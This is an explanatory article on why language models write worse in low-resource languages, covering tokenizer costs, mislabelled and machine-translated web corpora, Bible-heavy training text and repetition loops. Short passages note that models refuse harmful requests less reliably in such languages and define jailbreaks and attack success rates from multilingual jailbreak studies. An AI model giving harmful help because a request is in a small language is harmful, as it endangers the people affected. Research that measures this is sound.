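# Degenerate generation and weaker safety behaviour in low-resource languages

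## What a low-resource language is and how a model learns one

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for software to learn from. Most of the world's languages are low-resource, including Māori, Yoruba and Quechua. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a language almost entirely from examples of it. Where examples are scarce, the models write worse. They repeat a phrase over and over, switch to another language halfway through, or produce fluent but false sentences. In many tests, they also refuse harmful requests less reliably than in English.

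### Text, not speakers

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and Icelandic about 370,000, yet Icelandic has nearly four times as many crawled web pages, according to Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of 30 languages. They attribute this to the Philippine internet being largely in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers and 0.7% of crawled pages, while English has 18.5% of speakers and 42.1% of pages.

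These page shares come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. Filtered versions of its archive made up more than 80% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

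Developers rarely publish what they train on, so researchers use a language's share of Common Crawl as a stand-in. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses the same cutoffs as many safety studies. Languages above 1% are high-resource (English, German, Japanese), those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource (Arabic, Hindi, Persian), and those below 0.1% are low-resource. The lowest band includes Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili, as well as isiZulu and isiXhosa, for which *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) gives exact shares. An older, undated count from Greenstone, a digital-library project in New Zealand, found 38,724 addresses for Māori out of more than 11.4 billion in twelve months of crawls, and the project discarded about a quarter of the 38,724.

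| Language | Share of crawled pages | Pages in a crawl of two billion | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 820 million | Burkert and colleagues |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 13 million | Burkert and colleagues |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 760,000 | Burkert and colleagues |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 200,000 | Burkert and colleagues |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 22,000 | Marx and Dunaiski |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 20,000 | Burkert and colleagues |
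| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 14,000 | Marx and Dunaiski |
| Māori | 0.0003% | 7,000 | Greenstone |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 2,000 | Burkert and colleagues |

The lowest band is therefore very wide. Icelandic and Fijian both count as low-resource, and Icelandic has several hundred times as many pages.

The shares are also approximate, despite their decimals. Common Crawl runs a language detector over each HTML page and counts only the main language it finds. The detector can identify 160 languages, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts those in non-Latin scripts. The detector can also mislabel a page, and a page in a small language may be machine-translated. A language's share of pages is also not the same as its share of words.

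Studies classify languages by resource level in different ways. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) places Bengali in its medium band but lists it as low-resource when describing MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test prompts from 2023. Burkert and colleagues place Tamil in their middle tier despite its crawl share of 0.049%, because they also weigh institutional and digital support. Sorting languages into resource classes goes back to a six-level taxonomy that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues note in *The Token Tax* (2025) that 88% of the world's languages fall into the taxonomy's lowest level.

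A language can lack resources other than raw text. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that Persian, with 0.70% of crawled pages, has plenty of text but is short of annotation, meaning examples that people have labelled or graded. This matters because a model learns to write from raw text but learns when to refuse largely from graded examples.

### Splitting text into tokens

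Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte, and the model takes in and produces text one token at a time. The most common way to build the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, is byte-pair encoding. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) explains it with the string "she_shakes_shoes". The procedure starts with the string's sixteen characters as separate tokens. It finds the most frequent neighbouring pair, "s" and "h", and merges it into a new token, "sh". Next it merges "_" and "sh", then "e" and "s". After these three merges, the string takes nine tokens instead of sixteen. Real tokenizers continue until the vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens.

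The tokenizer merges the most frequent sequences, so one built mostly on English text ends up with whole English words as single tokens. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet with tone marks and dots under letters, and its words break into more pieces. Each character in the Amharic script takes three bytes, and a tokenizer built on little Amharic text may have to split characters into individual bytes. Both languages therefore need more tokens than English for the same content, which is called the token tax.

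In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) measured the tax by counting tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in parallel translations. With o200k_base, a vocabulary OpenAI introduced in 2024, Yoruba needed 3.14 times as many tokens as English, and Amharic needed 6.76 times as many. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) lists the price of GPT-5, which uses that vocabulary, as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Together, these figures give the following.

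| | English | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the same passage | 100 | 314 | 676 |
| Cost of a million English tokens' worth of input and as much output | $12.50 | $39.25 | $84.50 |
| Content that fits in a 128,000-token context window, in English tokens | 128,000 | 40,800 | 18,900 |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. It holds about a seventh as much Amharic text as English. Answers in Amharic also take longer to generate because they require more tokens.

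The exact multiples depend on the text and the method. Churchill and Skiena compared 997 pairs of translated sentences and found a multiple of 5.91 for Amharic with the same vocabulary. Câmara's Yoruba figure may be somewhat too high. For Vietnamese, another language with many accents, he has 3.56 where Churchill and Skiena have 1.50. One possible cause is a source file that stores each accent as a separate character. Somide's multiples, 1.85 for Yoruba and 7.36 for Amharic, compare tokens per word. Because languages differ in how many words a sentence needs, this measure overstates the relative token count of a language that packs a clause into one long word.

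The tax depends on more than how little text a language has. Quechua makes up a thousandth of a percent of crawled pages but has a tax of only 1.59 in Câmara's count, because it uses the Latin alphabet with few accents. Developers can also lower the tax. In Somide's per-word measure, Amharic's figure falls from 7.36 with OpenAI's vocabulary to 2.47 with Gemma 4, an open model from Google whose larger vocabulary appears to cover the Ethiopic script.

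It is less clear whether the tax also harms comprehension. Lundin and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and compared accuracy with tokens per word. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relation was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. Somide found almost no correlation for GPT-4o across 15 languages (r = 0.039). Amharic scored 59.3% and Wolof 37.0%, even though Amharic had by far the highest tax and Wolof a low one.

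The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Lundin and colleagues' data, too, GPT-4o shows a significant relation in only one subject out of five, and in none after the correction. They also acknowledge that languages with many tokens per word tend to have little training text, and that their design cannot separate the two. Using more tokens per word certainly raises the cost and reduces how much text fits in the context. The evidence that it also affects comprehension separately is weak, and the amount of training text seems to matter more.

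### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a long stretch of text by assigning a probability to every possible token. An algorithm then compares this prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | tokens before it). Over trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, grammar, facts and style at the same time.

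A model uses the same parameters for every language, but it trains on far more text in some languages than in others. If the training data matched the crawl shares, it would contain about 37,000 English pages for each page in isiZulu, although developers filter and reweight the crawl before training. Some of what a model learns from English carries over to other languages, which is why it can produce sensible text in a language that barely appears in its training data, but the carry-over is incomplete. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again, then had three other models grade how much of the meaning survived. The grades correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's crawl share (r = 0.86). They also found that the disadvantage for low-resource languages was shrinking with each generation of models.

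### Instruction and preference training

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers (instruction training). Next, in preference training, people or other models rate alternative answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind rated higher. During this stage, the model learns to decline requests such as those for help with fraud.

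Both kinds of training use far less text than pretraining, and most of the safety examples are in English. Marx and Dunaiski give this as a reason safeguards are weaker in small languages. A model can refuse a harmful request in Yoruba only if it understands the request and if what it learned from English refusals carries over. If either fails, the model gives an unsafe or useless answer.

Later training cannot easily make up for thin pretraining either. Câmara, who founded a company that develops its own language models, argues that a model adapted for a new country or language keeps most of what matters from the original: the tokenizer, the knowledge and the cultural defaults. He cites earlier experiments in which models learned new facts slowly at this stage and hallucinated more as they learned them. His commercial interest is a reason for caution about the broader argument, but his point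 about the tokenizer is straightforward, because the model's input layer is built around one vocabulary and a developer who changes the vocabulary has to train that layer again.

### Choosing each next token

When a user sends a request, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

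T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

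The procedure never goes back to fix an error, so a wrong token becomes part of the context for every later choice. One continuation usually scores well above the rest when the model has had plenty of training data in a language, but with very little data the scores may be spread over many poor candidates, or the most probable token may belong to a related, larger language. The same answer also takes more tokens in a language with a high token tax, which creates more chances for error.

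### Six outcomes

In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same words or phrases. For example, when asked for a birthday greeting in Māori, it might write "ngā mihi, ngā mihi" until it hits the length limit. Output is off-target when some or all of it is in a language the user did not ask for. A bread recipe requested in Quechua is off-target if the steps turn into Spanish after the second line, even though the recipe itself may be good.

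A hallucination is harder to spot because the text reads well. A model summarising a Yoruba notice about a market that opens on Tuesday might add, in faultless Yoruba, that the governor will attend, even though the notice mentions no governor.

A deflection is an answer that neither helps nor refuses, often because the model did not understand the question. For example, someone who asks in Amharic how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt might receive a paragraph on the history of coffee. That is useless when the question is harmless, but when the question is harmful, a deflection looks like safe behaviour, and a researcher who counts only harmful answers will record it the same way as a refusal.

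The remaining two categories are refusal and harmful compliance. If a user asks in isiXhosa for help forging a bus pass, a model that says it will not help with forgery has refused, while one that explains how to make a convincing copy has complied harmfully. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Studies of jailbreaks report harmful compliance as the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. A model that declines to explain how to renew a bus pass has also refused, but wrongly, and researchers call this over-refusal. One answer can belong to two categories. For example, a refusal in English to a question in isiXhosa is both a refusal and off-target output.

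## Machine-translated and mislabelled text in web corpora

The automatic labels used to calculate each language's share of a web crawl are mostly correct for large languages. But if a developer collects every page labelled as a small language, most of the text may be in other languages, and much of the rest may be machine translation or scripture. A model trained on these pages learns the language from that mixture.

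### From web page to training text

Two groups publish both their corpora (large collections of text) and the programs that produce them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, worked with academic partners to release FineWeb2, which sorts 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 into 1,868 combinations of language and script (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *FineWeb2*, 2025). About a third of these combinations have 100 documents or fewer. HPLT, a European academic consortium, released about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, *HPLT 3.0*, 2025). Both groups identify the language of each crawled page, remove near-duplicates and filter for quality, and each of these steps can go wrong for a small language.

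Common Crawl finds pages by following links, and many multilingual sites link each page to its translations. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) warn that the crawler may therefore find translations of pages it already has more easily than other new pages, which could skew the crawl towards translated text.

Next, a language identifier labels each document with its language. It has to process billions of pages, so developers use small, fast classifiers. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev et al., 2026) explains the most common design, fastText. The program converts a text's words and short letter sequences into lists of numbers, adds them up and computes a score for each language it supports. Related languages share many letter sequences, which makes them hard to tell apart.

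A language identifier cannot correctly label text in a language it has no label for. OpenLID-v2, the identifier behind HPLT 3.0, had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, so it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. Half of the Bosnian corpus was Serbian. The identifier also assigned language labels to computer code, garbled characters and text in unlisted languages. In HPLT 3.0, much of this material was labelled as Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy. Fedorova and colleagues call such a label a "trash bin". Their new version of the identifier has a separate class for text that is not language.

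Quality filters are simple rules, many first written for English. One rule in FineWeb2 keeps a document only if it contains at least two of the language's most common words, which Penedo and colleagues took from its Wikipedia. The rule failed for Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers in Ghana. After language identification, the Dagbani collection held two terabytes of text, most of it English and German, and the rule removed very little. The Dagbani Wikipedia contained articles copied from English and not yet translated, so the list of common "Dagbani" words included English ones. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the collection.

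Deduplication programs compare short word sequences, group documents that share many of them and keep one from each group. This helps small languages. In HPLT's previous release, more than 20 language collections drew at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia, partly because the same pages recurred across crawls. After stricter deduplication, only seven did. But FineWeb2 compares documents only within each language, so an article translated into forty languages remains as forty documents. Developers also often repeat the remaining text to make up for its small volume, and repetition in training data is one suspected cause of repetition loops.

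### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate language identifier can produce an inaccurate corpus when the language is rare. Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is in Quechua, which matches its share of the crawl, and the identifier finds every Quechua page but also labels 1 in 1,000 of all other pages as Quechua. The table compares the result with English at the same error rate, in a crawl of two billion pages.

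| | English | Quechua |
|---|---|---|
| Pages really in the language | 820 million | 20,000 |
| Other pages that receive its label | 1.2 million | 2 million |
| Share of the collection that is correct | 99.9% | 1% |

About 99% of the Quechua collection is wrong. Penedo and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = (x × recall) / (x × recall + (1 − x) × FPR)

Precision is the share of collected pages that are in the language, and x is the language's share of the crawl. Recall is the share of the language's pages that the identifier finds. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of other pages that the identifier mislabels as being in the language. For Quechua, precision is 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001), or about 0.01. For nine out of ten collected pages to be in Quechua, the identifier could mislabel only about 1 in 900,000 of the other pages.

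Standard tests hide the problem because they contain similar amounts of text in each language. If half of the test pages were in Quechua, the same identifier would reach a precision of 99.9%. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages. The identifiers did well on test sets, but when people checked the web text they had collected, only about 5% was correctly labelled for many of the smaller languages.

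The language of web text is also harder to identify than that of test sentences. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label the language of 373,230 lines of web text, covering 109 languages, and then tested eight language identifiers. GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the drop. Replacing GlotLID with a large language model may not help, since GPT-5 scored 66.6 on a mixed set of African-language texts and GlotLID scored 90.6.

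Developers can reduce the errors, but they usually lose good text as well. For its 4.0 release, HPLT adopted a method that keeps a page only when two language identifiers agree. When Fedorova and colleagues tried this method on Twitter posts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed, so it would have discarded every post.

### What audits have found

The best-known audit is *Quality at a Glance* (2021), in which Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues examined 205 corpora for individual languages from five public datasets. Their 51 volunteers labelled about 100 random lines from each corpus as correct, in the wrong language, not language or, for paired texts, a wrong translation. Volunteers used dictionaries and web searches when no speaker of the language was available. They were told to be lenient, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality.

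Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct sentences in the sample, and fewer than half of the sentences were usable in 87. Much of the "Shona" text in mC4, a dataset Google built to train a multilingual model, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. In JW300, a collection from the website of Jehovah's Witnesses, about 12% of the language codes were for sign languages, but the text under those codes was mostly written English or Spanish.

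These problems had gone largely unnoticed because overall averages looked good. In mC4, 93% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by corpus size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally. The auditors deliberately chose many of the smallest corpora, so neither figure describes the web as a whole.

More recent corpora have better tools behind them, and the results vary widely.

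| Corpus and language | Text in the right language | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0, Yoruba | 89–96% | Oepen and colleagues |
| HPLT 3.0, Asturian | 69–81% | Oepen and colleagues |
| HPLT 3.0, Bosnian | 25–34% | Oepen and colleagues |
| FineWeb2, Bavarian | 69% before a final filter, 95% after | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb2, Gilaki | 2% before, 27% after | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb2, Moroccan Arabic | 2% before, 4% after | Penedo and colleagues |

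The HPLT figures are 95% confidence intervals from samples of 50 to 1,000 documents per language. For FineWeb2, native speakers labelled 2,000 documents in each of the three languages. FineWeb2's final filter keeps a document only if it contains a word that is common in the language and rare in others, or its web address indicates the language.

A shortage of text does not by itself predict a bad corpus. Yoruba does well, while Bosnian does badly despite having far more text. The worst cases are languages spelled similarly to a larger relative: Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, resembles Persian, and Moroccan Arabic resembles Standard Arabic. Lombard, spoken in northern Italy, is also confused with its neighbours. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of Lombard corpora, found that only 12% of the HPLT 3.0 sample was correct and that much of the rest was in Romansh, Ladin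 and Piedmontese.

Text in the right language can also be defective. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for systematic faults. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing where they came from. The agent found 1.4 million documents from a machine-generated content farm, a network of sites that mass-produce pages. These made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words, and had passed the language, duplicate and quality checks. The speaker judged 74% of the sampled pages from the farm to be defective, compared with 8% of pages drawn at random. Slovak has five million speakers and a fairly large web presence. Languages with a smaller web presence are less likely to have anyone checking their corpora for such faults.

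### Machine translation on the web

Thompson and colleagues made the largest count of translated text on the web. They took sentence pairs that other researchers had matched across Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 and joined them into groups of sentences with the same meaning. The groups contained 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of these sentences were in groups that spanned three or more languages.

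That figure is a share of the translated sentences, including the originals, not of the web. In the crawls, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences had at least one translation. The team concludes that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in smaller languages, but it could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only the 54 largest of its 90 languages. For the 36 smallest, the conclusion rests on the pattern among the translations. A translated sentence in one of the ten smallest languages appeared in 8.6 languages on average, including its own, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest.

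The evidence that machines produced these translations is also indirect. An automatic quality score fell from 74.5 for sentences that appear in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more, as one would expect if people translate a text into one or two languages and software translates it into many. The team measured this only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, where the scoring tool is most reliable.

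Text that appears in many languages is also more likely to be conversation and opinion. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and this category made up 22.5% of those with one translation and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. When the team looked up 100 such sentences, most came from articles that needed little expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The team inferred from the content, without examining anyone's financial accounts, that the likely motive is advertising revenue. Such an article is cheap to write in English and costs almost nothing to translate into thirty more languages, so a few readers in each language may be enough to make it profitable.

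The count ends in early 2020, and later audits do not replace it. HPLT's inspectors used the label "unnatural" for documents with very obvious machine translation, but also for keyword lists and standard page text. They estimated that 0–5% of Yoruba documents were unnatural. The judgement is also subjective. One Czech inspector marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%. In the Slovak audit, the agent flagged a set of sites as machine-translated, but the native speaker found only 1 of 14 sampled pages defective. The speaker was judging language and usefulness, so fluent machine translation would have passed.

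Automatic detectors cannot yet reliably identify machine-translated text. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area or translation system often fail on others, especially in low-resource languages.

### How machine translation changes a language

The safety benchmark *TukaBench* (2026) gives an idea of the errors in machine-translated text. Its annotators corrected machine translations into seven African languages, checking for mistranslations, grammatical errors, untranslated words, awkward phrasing, missing or invented content and cultural mismatches.

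A machine translation system that translates "it's raining cats and dogs" word for word produces a grammatical sentence about animals instead of rain. Yoruba uses tone marks and dots to distinguish words such as *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ̀* (vehicle) and *oko* (farm). If a system drops the marks and dots, all three become *oko*. A system with too little training data may also combine plausible parts into a word that no speaker uses.

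Machine translation also distorts register, the level of formality. Javanese has different everyday words for speaking to a friend and to an elder, so even the word for "eat" depends on the listener. English does not mark this difference, so a system translating from English has to guess the level or use one throughout. Systems that translate sentence by sentence can also misidentify what a pronoun refers to. A model trained on a lot of such text learns these patterns as ordinary usage.

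Datasets of paired sentences, which are used to train translation models, also contain pairs that are not translations of each other. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences are fluent and were true at the time, but the researchers suggest that such pairs could teach a model to invent facts.

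### Bible translations and narrow sources

For the smallest languages, scripture is often the main source of text. In FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 language collections (about 70%) take more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and Penedo and colleagues attribute this mostly to the Bible. HPLT 3.0 covers fewer, larger languages, but biblical sites still supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 of its collections, many of them for African languages.

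Web corpora for low-resource languages contain a lot of religious text, partly because missionaries and churches have translated the Bible into far more languages than anyone has translated news or medical advice. Language identification tools add to the imbalance. For most of the languages that GlotLID covers, scripture is the only clean text available to train it, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that it tends to select religious text from the web as a result. It may recognise a psalm but miss a football report in the same language. The resulting corpus then has a larger share of religious text than the language's web pages do.

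Bible translations have advantages as training text because skilled people usually wrote and checked them, and the spelling is consistent. But their range is narrow. They include words for sheep, vineyards and kings but not for vaccines or passwords, and they contain few of the questions, jokes and casual messages that people write to a chatbot. Several websites may also host the same translation, which adds pages to a corpus without adding much new text.

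### Effects on the trained model

The clearest evidence that mislabelled text harms a model comes from experiments with FineWeb2, in which Penedo and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their data. They trained one on every page that GlotLID had labelled Swahili, and another on the pages left after removing the 64% with the lowest confidence scores. The first scored 8.8 on a set of language tests and the second 10.9, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Removing duplicates and filtering for quality also improved the average score across nine languages.

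Swahili and Telugu were the only low-resource languages among the nine, and both have over a million documents in FineWeb2. Smaller languages often have no suitable tests. Oepen and colleagues had to drop even Basque and Galician from a similar comparison because scores on the available tests did not rise reliably as the models trained.

For a wider range of languages, the evidence is correlational. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with translation quality in 21 languages, using a model trained on some of the audited datasets and similar ones. Translation quality correlated with the share of correct sentences (ρ = 0.44), more strongly with the amount of data (ρ = 0.66), and most strongly with the product of the two (ρ = 0.73), which is roughly the number of correct sentences. This is consistent with the idea that wrong-language text mostly takes up space without helping the model,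 but other differences between the languages could also explain the correlations.

The evidence on training models with machine-translated text is mixed. Thompson and colleagues expect it to make models less fluent and more prone to hallucination, but they did not train a model to test this. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) tested the effect more directly by translating a large set of high-quality English web pages into nine languages and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. On reasoning tasks in those languages, the model matched or beat models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma that were trained on at least ten times as much data. Further training on a small amount of the translated text also produced the best results to date in Swahili and Welsh.

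These findings are compatible because the content farms translated poor English articles, often with old systems, while the experiment translated good ones with a system its team had chosen. The quality of the source text and of the translation may matter more than whether a machine did the translating. But reasoning tests mostly measure whether a model picks the right answer, and a model can do that while writing stiff Swahili in the wrong register. Oepen and colleagues, who also saw encouraging early results from translated training text, call for larger studies that measure the quality of the language.

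A model trained on little besides the Bible in a language would probably write in a biblical style and lack everyday words in that language. This is still an inference, as neither the FineWeb2 team nor the HPLT team tested it.

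## Repetition loops and output in the wrong language

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) gave a question in Twi to AfriqueQwen, an open model with extra training on African languages. It fell into a repetition loop, repeating "Enene, enene. Enene, enene." until it broke off in the middle of a word. They gave another Twi question to Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its answer was off-target, meaning in the wrong language: it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. In both failures, the tokens already written make the model more likely to continue with the same phrase or language.

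### How a loop sustains itself

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) define a loop as a text in which, from some position T onward, every token equals the one n places later:

wₜ = wₜ₊ₙ for all t ≥ T

Here, n is the length of the cycle in tokens. In "ngā mihi, ngā mihi, ngā mihi," n is three if each word and each comma is one token.

Suppose a model has just written a phrase and will repeat it with probability p, and that p stays the same each time. The chance of at least one further repeat is p, of at least two p², of at least three p³, and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of further repeats:

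p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

| Probability of each repeat | Expected further repeats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

In practice, p rises with each repeat. Suppose it is 0.5 for the first repeat, 0.8 for the second, 0.95 for the third and 0.99 from then on. The chance of reaching the third repeat is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 38%, and a loop that gets that far runs for another 99 repeats on average. The expected total is about 39 repeats, compared with 1 if p had stayed at 0.5, even though the phrase usually stops before the third repeat.

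The rise comes largely from copying. A language model's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and some of them match patterns. If "ngā" has just appeared, these heads find the earlier "ngā" and raise the score of whatever followed it, in this case "mihi". Each repeat adds another match. This copying doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works even in a language the model has barely learned.

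Mahaut and Franzon found that copying is not the only mechanism. They cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia, a family of small open research models, continue them with greedy decoding. The output looped in 82% of cases. They compared these natural loops with copied ones, which they produced by showing the model the same phrase twice. The probability of continuing the loop rose in both, but it started high in natural loops and low in copied ones. Some attention heads were active mainly in one kind of loop. Two others were active in both, but in natural loops they reached full strength only after the second repeat. This may mean that a loop can begin for some other reason, and that copying takes over once the phrase has appeared twice.

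A repetition loop looks like good text when measured by perplexity, a common metric, because the repeated tokens become so probable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p(token), so it is low when a model predicts the text well. A run of tokens with probability 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity in looping text and warns against relying on perplexity alone to detect loops.

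### Greedy decoding, sampling and penalties

The formula for expected repeats applies when the software draws tokens at random. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so a loop continues for as long as each next token of the repeated phrase remains the most probable.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues traced repetitive output to programs that always pick the most likely next word. People do not always write the most predictable word, and the probabilities of the words in human text vary a great deal. Text from these programs is more predictable than human writing and often repetitive.

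Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. The software keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and draws from that set. Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.9. The software keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the first token would continue a loop, the text has a one-in-three chance of leaving it. But if the repeated token's probability rises to 0.95, it is the only token kept, and top-p sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. The method therefore works best before the repeated token becomes that likely.

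Repetition penalties instead lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can break a loop that sampling cannot. One common version subtracts a fixed amount from the score of each of these tokens. Subtracting 1 from the score of a token with a probability of 0.9 lowers that probability to 0.77. A frequency penalty subtracts the amount once for each earlier use, so after three uses the same token's probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.31.

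A repetition penalty lowers the probability of correct repeats as well as faulty ones, and many languages repeat words or syllables as part of their grammar. Indonesian *anak* means "child" and *anak-anak* "children". Māori *paki* means "to pat" and *pakipaki* "to clap". If the tokenizer splits *anak-anak* into its parts, a penalty makes the second *anak* less likely even though the grammar requires it. A penalty may also affect scripts that tokenizers split into bytes. Every character in the main Amharic range begins with the same byte, so a penalty on single-byte tokens would apply to almost every character. Both effects are predictions from how penalties work rather than measured harms, and their size would depend on the tokenizer and the strength of the penalty.

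### Repetition in the training text

Later work looked for the cause in what the models had read. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

The six words "ngā mihi ngā mihi ngā mihi" contain five pairs of adjacent words, two of them distinct, so rep-2 is 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Li and colleagues sorted the passages in each of five datasets by this score, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

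The correlation could reflect other differences between the passages. In a more direct test, the team trained models on complete datasets but randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism, so the models could not rely on those phrases for prediction. These models repeated themselves much less.

In Meta's open OPT models, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. In an experiment with Meta's Llama 2, instruction training reduced repetition when the training text contained little of it.

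| Further training of Llama 2 | rep-2 of the training text | rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca plus instructions built from Wikipedia text | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Instructions built from Wikipedia text only | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The finding may matter for small languages, whose corpora can include keyword lists, page menus and a large share of scripture. Psalm 136, for example, repeats the same refrain in all 26 verses. But Li and colleagues worked with English text. They also measured repetition within a passage, so their result does not show that training on the same document several times causes loops.

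### Simpler behaviour under uncertainty

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) attribute loops to a lack of knowledge. They treat repetition and hallucination as fallbacks that a model produces when it has no well-supported continuation. Repeating an earlier phrase is the simplest fallback because the phrase already fits the context, while inventing a plausible new fact takes more skill.

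The researchers created uncertainty by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They then labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated. The Pythia models came in different sizes trained on the same data, with copies saved at many points during training. This let the researchers vary size and amount of training separately.

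After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. With more training, it repeated less and gave more answers, both correct and invented. Larger models showed the same changes relative to smaller ones. Within a single answer, a model usually listed correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Even when the prompt did not ask for 25 items, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as Pythia models grew, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

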